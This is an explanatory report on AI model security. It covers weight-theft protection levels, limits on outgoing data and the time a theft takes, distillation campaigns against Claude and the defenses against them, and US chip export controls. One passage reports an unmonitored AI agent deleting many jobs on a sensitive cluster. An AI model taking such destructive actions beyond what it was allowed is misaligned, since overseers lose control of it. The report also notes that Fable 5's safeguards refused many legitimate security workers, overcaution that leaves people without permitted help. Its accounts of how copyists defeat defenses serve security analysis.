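RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff at AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. It then defined a security level (SL) to match each group.

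| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hacking agencies, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

Even SL5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for implementing the level, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" operations by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

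Leading companies are still well short of that. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently withstand sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use newly discovered flaws. That would put them all below SL5 and probably below SL4. Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' defenses, but it had little to gain by admitting that its own are weak.

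### What companies have promised

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its list of those attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, insiders with basic access, and state-sponsored groups whose attacks did not single out Anthropic. Anthropic excluded state hackers who specifically targeted it, sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state.

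"Most attackers" is therefore a claim about how many attackers the company can stop, and it excludes the most capable ones. It also excludes some people who may need little hacking skill, because in February 2026 Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access.

Anthropic has measures that make theft harder for these people. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission soon expires. Staff computers run only approved software. These were among more than 100 controls that Anthropic introduced for ASL-3.

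*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google, whose data centers run Claude, could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. Anthropic requires such partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders. Those controls should hinder a rogue employee at a cloud company, but they would do less against the company itself, which is probably deterred more by what it would lose if it were caught.

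The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also says that security roughly at SL4 would probably be needed for models that can replace the rare experts required to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that can automate the work of top research teams. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic commits to following it only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had previously committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones.

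This argument has some merit when two companies have equally dangerous models. A thief will target the company with weaker security, so improving the other company's security gains little time. The argument is much weaker when only one company's model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic believed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities found nowhere else, and for as long as that was true, a thief could not get them by stealing from a rival with poorer security.

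OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also tied their security to what their models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison of these and other companies' policies, found that every developer promised to protect more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. The policies also set conditions for halting development if the protections were inadequate. These promises depend heavily on who decides that a model is dangerous enough, and when.

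### A limit on outgoing data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, this slows down anyone trying to copy them. Anthropic said in 2025 that an unusual flow of data can alert its security team, who can then block it. The company called its limits preliminary, but hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish copying a model before someone noticed, even after breaking through most other defenses.

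The limit is a delaying safeguard in its purest form, because it does not stop the thief from taking any particular part of the file. It only sets the pace:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, and copying is limited to 1 megabyte a second. A full copy takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. At a tenth of that rate, it takes about 231 days.

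By Schwartau's rule, the theft fails if copying the weights takes longer than detecting the theft and responding. If the security team notices the copying on day 10 and cuts it off on day 11, the thief has less than half the file and no working model. If the team notices on day 22 and needs two days to respond, the thief finishes. With the lower transfer limit, the thief would have only about a tenth of the file by day 24.

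The calculation assumes that the thief has to move all 2 terabytes through a single channel. Copying takes less time if the thief can compress the file or use several channels with separate limits. The table shows how much less, assuming that compression halves the file and that there are four channels.

| What the thief can do | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 0.1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
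| Copy the full file through one channel | 23 days | 231 days |
| Compress the file to half its size | 12 days | 116 days |
| Use four channels at once | 6 days | 58 days |
| Do both | 3 days | 29 days |

A company that needs two weeks to detect and stop a theft is safe in all of these cases with the lower limit, but in only one with the higher limit. It could deal with the extra channels by limiting the total data flow instead of each channel separately.

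The company cannot keep lowering the limit, though, because customers need to receive the model's answers. A megabyte holds about 170,000 English words, so a data center that sends out more text than that each second could not operate under the higher limit in the example. A cluster of computers used only for research has no customers, so the company can restrict it more tightly.

The limit also works only if the weights stay behind it. According to the talk *Security*, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this is becoming less common. Someone who steals a disk containing the weights avoids the 23-day wait. Cutting off a thief also doesn't help for long if he can get back in, because he can keep what he has already copied and continue from there.

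Detection may be the least certain part of the calculation. The Next Web reports that in April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to some of its models. It shut off their access within 90 minutes, but by then they had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They took no weights, but a thief copying a 2-terabyte file at 1 megabyte a second would have had about 60% of it in that time.

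The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because the contractors came in through a supplier's platform rather than the systems that hold the weights. But Anthropic's monitoring of its own systems has also had gaps. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an AI agent deleted many computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring the agent, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Copying a file causes no such damage, so staff might not have noticed it. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still does not cover everyone who uses sensitive clusters.

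### How stolen weights lose value

RAND points out that once a company has published a model's weights, securing particular copies no longer has any value. Much the same is true once someone else publishes a model that is just as good, because a thief then has little that other people cannot download for free.

This gives a low data limit a second use, even if nobody detects the theft. Suppose the weights of Mythos Preview took up 2 terabytes and a thief had started copying them on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model. At 1 megabyte a second, he would have finished on April 30, at least three months before the release of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to it on some tests of hacking ability. At a tenth of that rate, he would have finished on November 24, roughly three months after GLM-5.3 came out, and the theft would have been almost pointless for that kind of hacking.

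Stolen weights also lose value for a company that wants to compete with the leading developers, because customers will compare the stolen model with the best ones they can buy. To keep up, the company would have to steal every new generation.

However, a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon will still be able to do so when experts consider it obsolete. If a similar open-weight model were released, the theft would add less risk because other people would have the same ability, but the total danger would be greater. If none were released, the thief might have the only unguarded copy for years.

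A thief may also use a temporary lead to gain a lasting one. A model that can do the work of a large team of AI researchers might help the thief build a better model before the stolen one became outdated, so the theft could remain valuable even after the stolen weights were obsolete. Delaying the theft by a few months could therefore matter more for such a model than for one that only answers customers' questions.

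### What the protection costs

When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs, within the 5% to 10% it had expected to need. Other staff also lose some time because they must wait for approvals and cannot install whatever software they like. People with privileged access to cloud systems must log in again every hour. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes so that the extra checks would not slow its engineers much.

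Small companies may find the burden much heavier. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter of METR describes a conversation with someone at an AI developer who said the company might have to stop its research and put its entire team of 30 people to work on security to meet the higher requirements.

Protecting weights against states could require still greater sacrifices. One option is to keep them on isolated networks, with no ordinary connection to the internet. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in May 2026 the company doubted this would be feasible within one or two years. The company also postponed a study of the costs by four and a half months so that staff could work on more basic improvements. By October, it had built prototypes to test how much productivity it would lose, but had put less effort into the physical security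 that such a network would need. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The basic improvements will also take time. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by July 2027, but it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both forecasts are right, the models that most need the better security could arrive months before that security is in place. The company also says it cannot promise any particular level of protection against future attackers, because they keep adapting.

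### Known leaks

In its 2024 report, RAND counted one leak, or possibly two, of models then among the best in the world. A language model from Meta appeared online in early 2023, and the head of Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. Neither company could get its weights back. These cases show that a leak is irreversible, but they provide little evidence of how long strong safeguards would delay a determined adversary.

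If states had stolen weights from leading developers, the public probably wouldn't know. Theft leaves the developer's copy in place, a spy has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to announce it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a policy framework that classifies unauthorized removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If governments required companies to report such incidents, outsiders would at least learn about the thefts that companies detect.

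### Whether to aim at stopping states

In an essay published by IFP, an American think tank, some of the people who developed RAND's security levels call for a national effort in the United States to reach the highest one, SL5. They argue that AI systems are becoming part of the economy and national defense, and that AI will also make weaker attackers more dangerous. If they are right about attackers, a company may soon need defenses designed for state hackers just to keep out criminals.

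Strengthening other safeguards may also lead to more attempts to steal weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive for theft to grow as it checks customers more carefully and makes its models harder to copy through their outputs. A rival that can no longer use or copy a model by posing as a customer has more reason to pay for a break-in.

The main objection is that SL5 may be unattainable. Painter notes that people disagree about how well a company can keep a state from stealing its models, and for how long. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks support this concern, at least for the next year or two. A company might spend heavily, slow down its research and still lose its weights to a state willing to keep trying.

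A state could also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack this knowledge. A person can pass some of it on in a brief conversation, which a limit on outgoing data would not stop. But the state would still need the chips, data and time to train its own model, whereas stolen weights are ready to use. Protecting the weights can therefore gain time even when the know-how has leaked, and it gains the most time against adversaries who cannot afford to train a large model.

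The objection that SL5 cannot hold forever is less serious if a model needs protection only for a limited time. For many abilities, security that delays theft by a state for eight months may be enough, because a comparable open-weight model is likely to exist by then. A model with a dangerous ability that nobody else is likely to reproduce soon needs protection for much longer, and no company has shown that it can provide that. Until one can, the developer could keep the weights of such a model in fewer data centers, which would give thieves fewer places to attack but also limit how many customers the developer could serve.

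## Measures against copying a model through its outputs

A rival that cannot steal a model's weights can still copy much of the model's ability by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. AI developers call this distillation. They often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service forbid customers from using the method to build a competitor. In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing so.

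### How a student learns from a teacher

To copy a model, an adversary sends it questions, saves its answers and trains a second model to predict them piece by piece. Researchers call the copied model the teacher and the second model the student. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful, because the student can learn from them how to break a problem into steps.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists results for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and a student model that uses about a fifth as many parameters at a time. On competition mathematics, the student scored 92.8% and R1 97.3%. The gap was much wider on difficult science questions, where the student scored 49.1% compared with R1's 71.5%.

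A single request rarely shows that someone is copying a model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mathematician may ask a model to prove a theorem, and a copyist may send the same request to improve a student model's mathematics. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

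The teacher's safeguards may not reach the student. Classifiers and monitoring run on the computers of the teacher's developer, so copying the teacher's answers does not copy them. A student can learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data include refusals, but someone copying the teacher for its abilities has little reason to collect them. The student's developer can choose to add its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gives no figures for this.

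### The accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It traced them through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. In September, it reported further campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
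|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |

The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The counts measure traffic, not all of which became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, for example, passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's work, and saved at least some for training.

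*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published a day after the February accusation, carried no reply from the three companies. DeepSeek had faced a similar charge over R1 in 2025, and its researchers later rebutted it. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in a June letter, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the charge reflected American anxiety about losing the lead.

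The US government has sided with the American companies. A White House memo in April condemned covert distillation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six China-based companies of distillation, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

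### Bans, identity checks and detection

The simplest defense is to close the accounts used for copying. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies use resellers that open accounts under false identities and replace any that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

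Anthropic can require users it finds suspicious to prove who they are. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because resellers often posed as them. Students, researchers and new companies therefore bear much of the inconvenience. The checks don't stop a company from buying conversations from someone else.

Copying is easier to detect by looking at many accounts together than by judging each alone. In the February campaigns, the average account had only about 700 exchanges, as many as a busy programmer might have. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, synchronized timing and repetitive prompts, and tries to trace accounts to one organization so that it can ban them together. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But Javaheri and colleagues judge from public reports that such detection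 mostly comes after the copying, when the student's developer already has the data.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to make extra accounts less useful without identifying them. Normally, if K accounts each collect T answers, a model trained on those answers has a gap between its performance on the training data and on new cases that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). A copyist with 100 accounts can therefore make this gap ten times smaller than a copyist with one account can. The defense links the answers that different accounts receive to similar questions, so that they add less new information. In its simplest version, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so the other 99 accounts do not bring the tenfold reduction.

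Anthropic also has classifiers that block requests it confidently identifies as copying. Its safeguards against hacking can also hinder copying. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker. Fable 5's safeguards held, though they also refused many legitimate security workers. But Zhipu had another way to give hacking skills to GLM-5.3, which it released soon afterwards. GLM-5.3 might have been even more skilled if Zhipu had been able to train it on Fable 5's outputs, so the safeguards may have delayed Zhipu somewhat.

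### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. This hinders simple copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that training a student model directly on answers, with or without summaries, was not very effective.

Showing summaries instead of a model's full reasoning hinders a more determined copyist much less. Javaheri and colleagues tested student models that were trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from which attempts succeed. Leading developers already train their own models this way. After this training, students that had learned from material based on summaries did about as well on mathematics as those that had learned from the full reasoning. This held for students copying either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. The students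 had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the large models that Chinese companies train.

Hiding a model's reasoning takes information away from outside researchers, whether or not it hinders copying. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert writes that Google's Gemini used to show its reasoning, and that prominent early research on how models reason built on it. He says Google then hid the reasoning, probably for fear of distillation. Many companies have also stopped revealing the probabilities their models assign to each possible next word. Researchers can still study open-weight models, which show their full reasoning, but they can no longer look for the same errors or habits in the most capable closed models. Customers also have less information for checking how a model reached an answer.

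### Altering the answers

Another approach is to write answers that help a reader but harm a student. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, did this by changing how a model chooses each token, or piece of a word. A model normally picks tokens according to their probability. Antidistillation sampling gives each token a score instead:

score = log p / τ + λ × Δ

Here p is the probability the teacher gives the token, and τ controls how random its sampling is. Δ estimates how much worse a student would get from training on that token, and λ sets the weight of Δ. The higher the score, the more often the teacher samples the token.

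To estimate Δ, the company uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. The company calculates which slight change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at a task such as mathematics, and makes a second copy with that change. If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push a student toward the same harmful change, so the token gets a high Δ.

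In tests on mathematics problems, the teacher could still get 70% right while the student did worse after training on its answers than if it had never trained on them. When Savani and colleagues made the teacher's choices more random instead, its accuracy had to fall to 20% to harm the student as much.

This protection can worsen the answers customers receive. At a setting where the teacher got about 71% of problems right, one sample answer repeats the word "fiber" at the start before correctly working out a painter's earnings. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method can make a model switch languages in the middle of answering an English question. Hartman and Choraria (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, add that such oddities erode users' trust and help copyists recognize and discard the spoiled answers. The protection also requires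 the company to run both copies of the stand-in for every token.

Later tests showed that much of the protection disappears when the copyist makes more effort. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), the defense originally cut the student's accuracy by about 40% while cutting the teacher's by 20%. A copyist who processed the answers before training recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. One who could also send at least twice as many queries recovered almost all of it at the three mildest settings tested.

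Reinforcement learning weakened the defense further. Javaheri and colleagues tested the defense at settings that reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students of the teachers at 10% and 30% did almost as well as a student whose teacher had no defense. At 86% the harm to the student lasted, but no customer would want a teacher that performed so badly. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a company to accept.

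Other defenses of this type have had mixed results. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations and found that most gave limited protection even against the simplest copyist. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) describes a defense that alters the style of the answers. Student models still did poorly when trained on answers that an older paraphrasing program had rewritten, but a copyist today would probably use a stronger one.

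The three US agencies advise companies to alter answers only for suspected copyists, which spares most customers. But the defense then depends on detecting copyists, and a customer who is wrongly suspected gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

### How much time the measures gain

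A ban has to come very early to deprive a copyist of useful data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so a copyist would need 160,000 to 400,000 exchanges. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have collected that many in one to three hours. A company training a leading model probably wants far more data, including data from each new model it copies. MiniMax, for example, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

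Estimates of what the copying contributed vary widely. The US agencies say it significantly shortens development, but don't say by how much. Some of their evidence is hard to assess. They list GPT-5 among the models whose outputs were used to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after the original versions of both. If the agencies are right, they must mean later updates.

Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their models meaningfully. He still did not consider this improvement crucial, and doubted that anyone could easily express it as a gap in time. But Anthropic later reported an Alibaba campaign more than eleven times the size of MiniMax's.

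Epoch AI guesses, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation lets a company reach similar ability with several times less computing power. It doubts that this fully makes up for the tenfold advantage of the leading American companies.

Others think Chinese companies could easily replace American models as teachers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at Zyphra, an AI company that distills from other models, argues that copied answers mainly give a student model a start and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Chinese companies could pay human experts to write the examples instead, as American ones do, though this is slower and more expensive. DeepSeek has also trained a reasoning model with no such examples. Javaheri and colleagues' experiments partly support this view. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every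 case, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both, so copying still helped.

Someone who wants to copy a model through its outputs can also train on a different model's outputs. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines lawfully used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start training its own model.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these substitutes. Suppose that distilling from the best teacher cuts the computing power a company needs by a factor of s, that the best substitute cuts it by a factor of r, and that the company's computing power grows by a factor of g each year. If the company loses the best teacher, it needs s/r times as much computing power to reach the same point, and growth takes this long to supply it:

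time gained in years = ln(s/r) / ln g

The table takes s as 3.

| Saving from the best substitute | Computing power triples each year | Computing power doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 12 months | 19 months |
| Twofold (r = 2) | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold (r = 2.5) | 2 months | 3 months |
| As good as the best teacher (r = 3) | 0 | 0 |

A company might gain a year or more if it could stop a rival from copying any model, but only a few months at most if it protects its own model while others remain open to copying. The delay is longer when computing power grows slowly, so controls on advanced chips, the other main limit on rivals, make protection against distillation more valuable. The calculation leaves out leaks and assumes that computing power is the rival's only constraint.

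Nobody has observed how fast these companies would have progressed without copying. No ban has fully cut any of them off, they do not publish everything they train on, and their own research and supply of chips changed in the same period. It is also hard to tell how much copying contributed to a single model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked just behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one independent index. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Fable 5. But because of the export order, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days by July 16. Copied answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training, but could hardly account for the long first stage, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

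### Commercial interest and public safety

Anthropic benefits from these measures even if they make nobody safer, because a rival that cannot copy Claude must spend more to compete with it. The public benefits if the delay keeps dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, or if defenders use the time to prepare. In its February post, Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" against distillation but named no defensive work that could be finished during the delay.

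Many commentators mocked the company, which had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That history is relevant to whether the company's complaint is fair, but not to whether copying is dangerous.

Some separate evidence supports the security claim. Zhipu particularly wanted hacking skills, and Anthropic accepted losing business from legitimate users to protect those skills. Chinese researchers have written about using distilled models for surveillance and military operations, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, though this does not show how much the copying improved those models. According to the White House memo in April, covertly distilled models match the originals only on selected tests, which would make them less dangerous than they look. Lebovic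 (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

A better test would be to train two student models from the same starting point with the same computing power, one with a leading model's answers and one without, and compare how much each could help with an attack. Anthropic has already studied what distillation adds to dangerous abilities. If it published the size of the effect, outsiders could judge how much of the case for these measures rests on security.

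## US controls on advanced chips

A Chinese company that wants to match the best American models needs a great deal of computing power, even if it trains its own models partly on the American models' answers. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. China now has far less computing power than the United States, but its best models are only months behind, and it is unclear how much of that gap the controls caused.

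### The rules since 2022

The United States restricts exports to China of finished AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies those chips with data, and the machines that make chips. The restrictions on machines began during Donald Trump's first term. In October 2022, the Biden administration banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as the A100, which Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, had released in 2020. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire writes that the aim was to keep China from gathering enough chips to develop AI models or run them at scale.

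The government tightened the chip rules in October 2023 and extended them to memory in December 2024. Policy has been less steady since then. In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which the Trump administration then declined to enforce. In April 2025, the government restricted exports to China of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports. In December, Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power.

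Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department would consider licenses to sell H200 chips to China case by case. Sales to China could not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, and sellers had to certify that they were not leaving those customers short. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips to China, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year.

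Few of these chips reached Chinese data centers. The official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, but Beijing was slow to let the chips in. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, or roughly 90,000 chips at the reported price of $27,000 each. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

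Also in November, the government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply controlled chips to any data center worldwide that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

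### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and news stories, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and investigators had detected about a quarter of the total, though the true share could be from 10% to 80%. This method gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sold, and gave about 700,000.

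The first method depends heavily on two cases, which make up almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could later account for only about 86,000 of them. If the missing chips never went to China, the first estimate is too high. But trade records also suggest extensive smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

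Congress is now investigating how much Nvidia knew. On December 1, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House investigators in a prepared statement that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the 11-hour interview, he had agreed that some Nvidia chips had gone there, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 without any formal warning from the government. The committee's chairman has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records, which should show whether it gave a warning. The Justice Department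 has also issued new subpoenas, according to *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

Investigations like these may deter other smugglers, but they come too late to delay whoever already has the chips. A smuggled chip is useful from the day someone installs it, and the Supermicro indictment came about a year after some of the shipments it describes.

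Chinese companies may have gained even more computing power by renting chips than through smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimated that they could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s. The upper figure is what would be left after American AI developers had taken their share, so it is a maximum, and there is no evidence that Chinese companies rent that much. Even the lower figure is about as large as the smuggling estimate, and most such renting was legal. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Until the November rule takes full effect, renting is probably the easiest remaining way to get a large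 amount of computing power.

### From a rule to a delay

Export controls take time to slow anyone down, partly because companies stockpile. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled foreign memory and the silicon dies that do a chip's calculations. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's most advanced chip manufacturer, made nearly three million of these dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of the stockpile in 2026. If so, Huawei will feel the full effect of the restriction on memory two years after it was imposed.

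Restrictions on chipmaking machines take even longer to have an effect, but may also last longer. Without the most advanced machines, China's main chipmaker, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own versions of these machines before 2030. Huawei can partly compensate by putting more silicon into each chip and connecting more chips, but this makes manufacturing faults more costly.

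A company short of chips has to choose between training models and serving customers. Training a leading model requires tens of thousands of chips working closely together, whereas answering customers' questions is easier to divide among smaller groups. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips for training delayed its next model. But a company can protect training by serving fewer customers, and then the shortage reduces its revenue with little visible effect on its models. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices and a different market may explain some of that gap.

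*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one company to match the leading American ones. It predicted that China would manage this for a while with stockpiled, smuggled and domestic chips, but fail once a single model required millions of them. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia now has an estimated 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This suggests that the shortage already affects China's largest projects, unless China has bigger sites that outsiders do not know about.

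### The gap in computing power

Analysts compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by the computing power of each chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's total would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production from the company's memory supplies, which limit how many chips it can finish.

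McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans under two alternative assumptions about Huawei's production. The often-quoted figures, which put Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, come from the higher assumption, that Huawei makes twice as many chips as the top public estimates. The Hudson Institute cites a third estimate, by the Institute for Progress, which compares Huawei with the whole United States.

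| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
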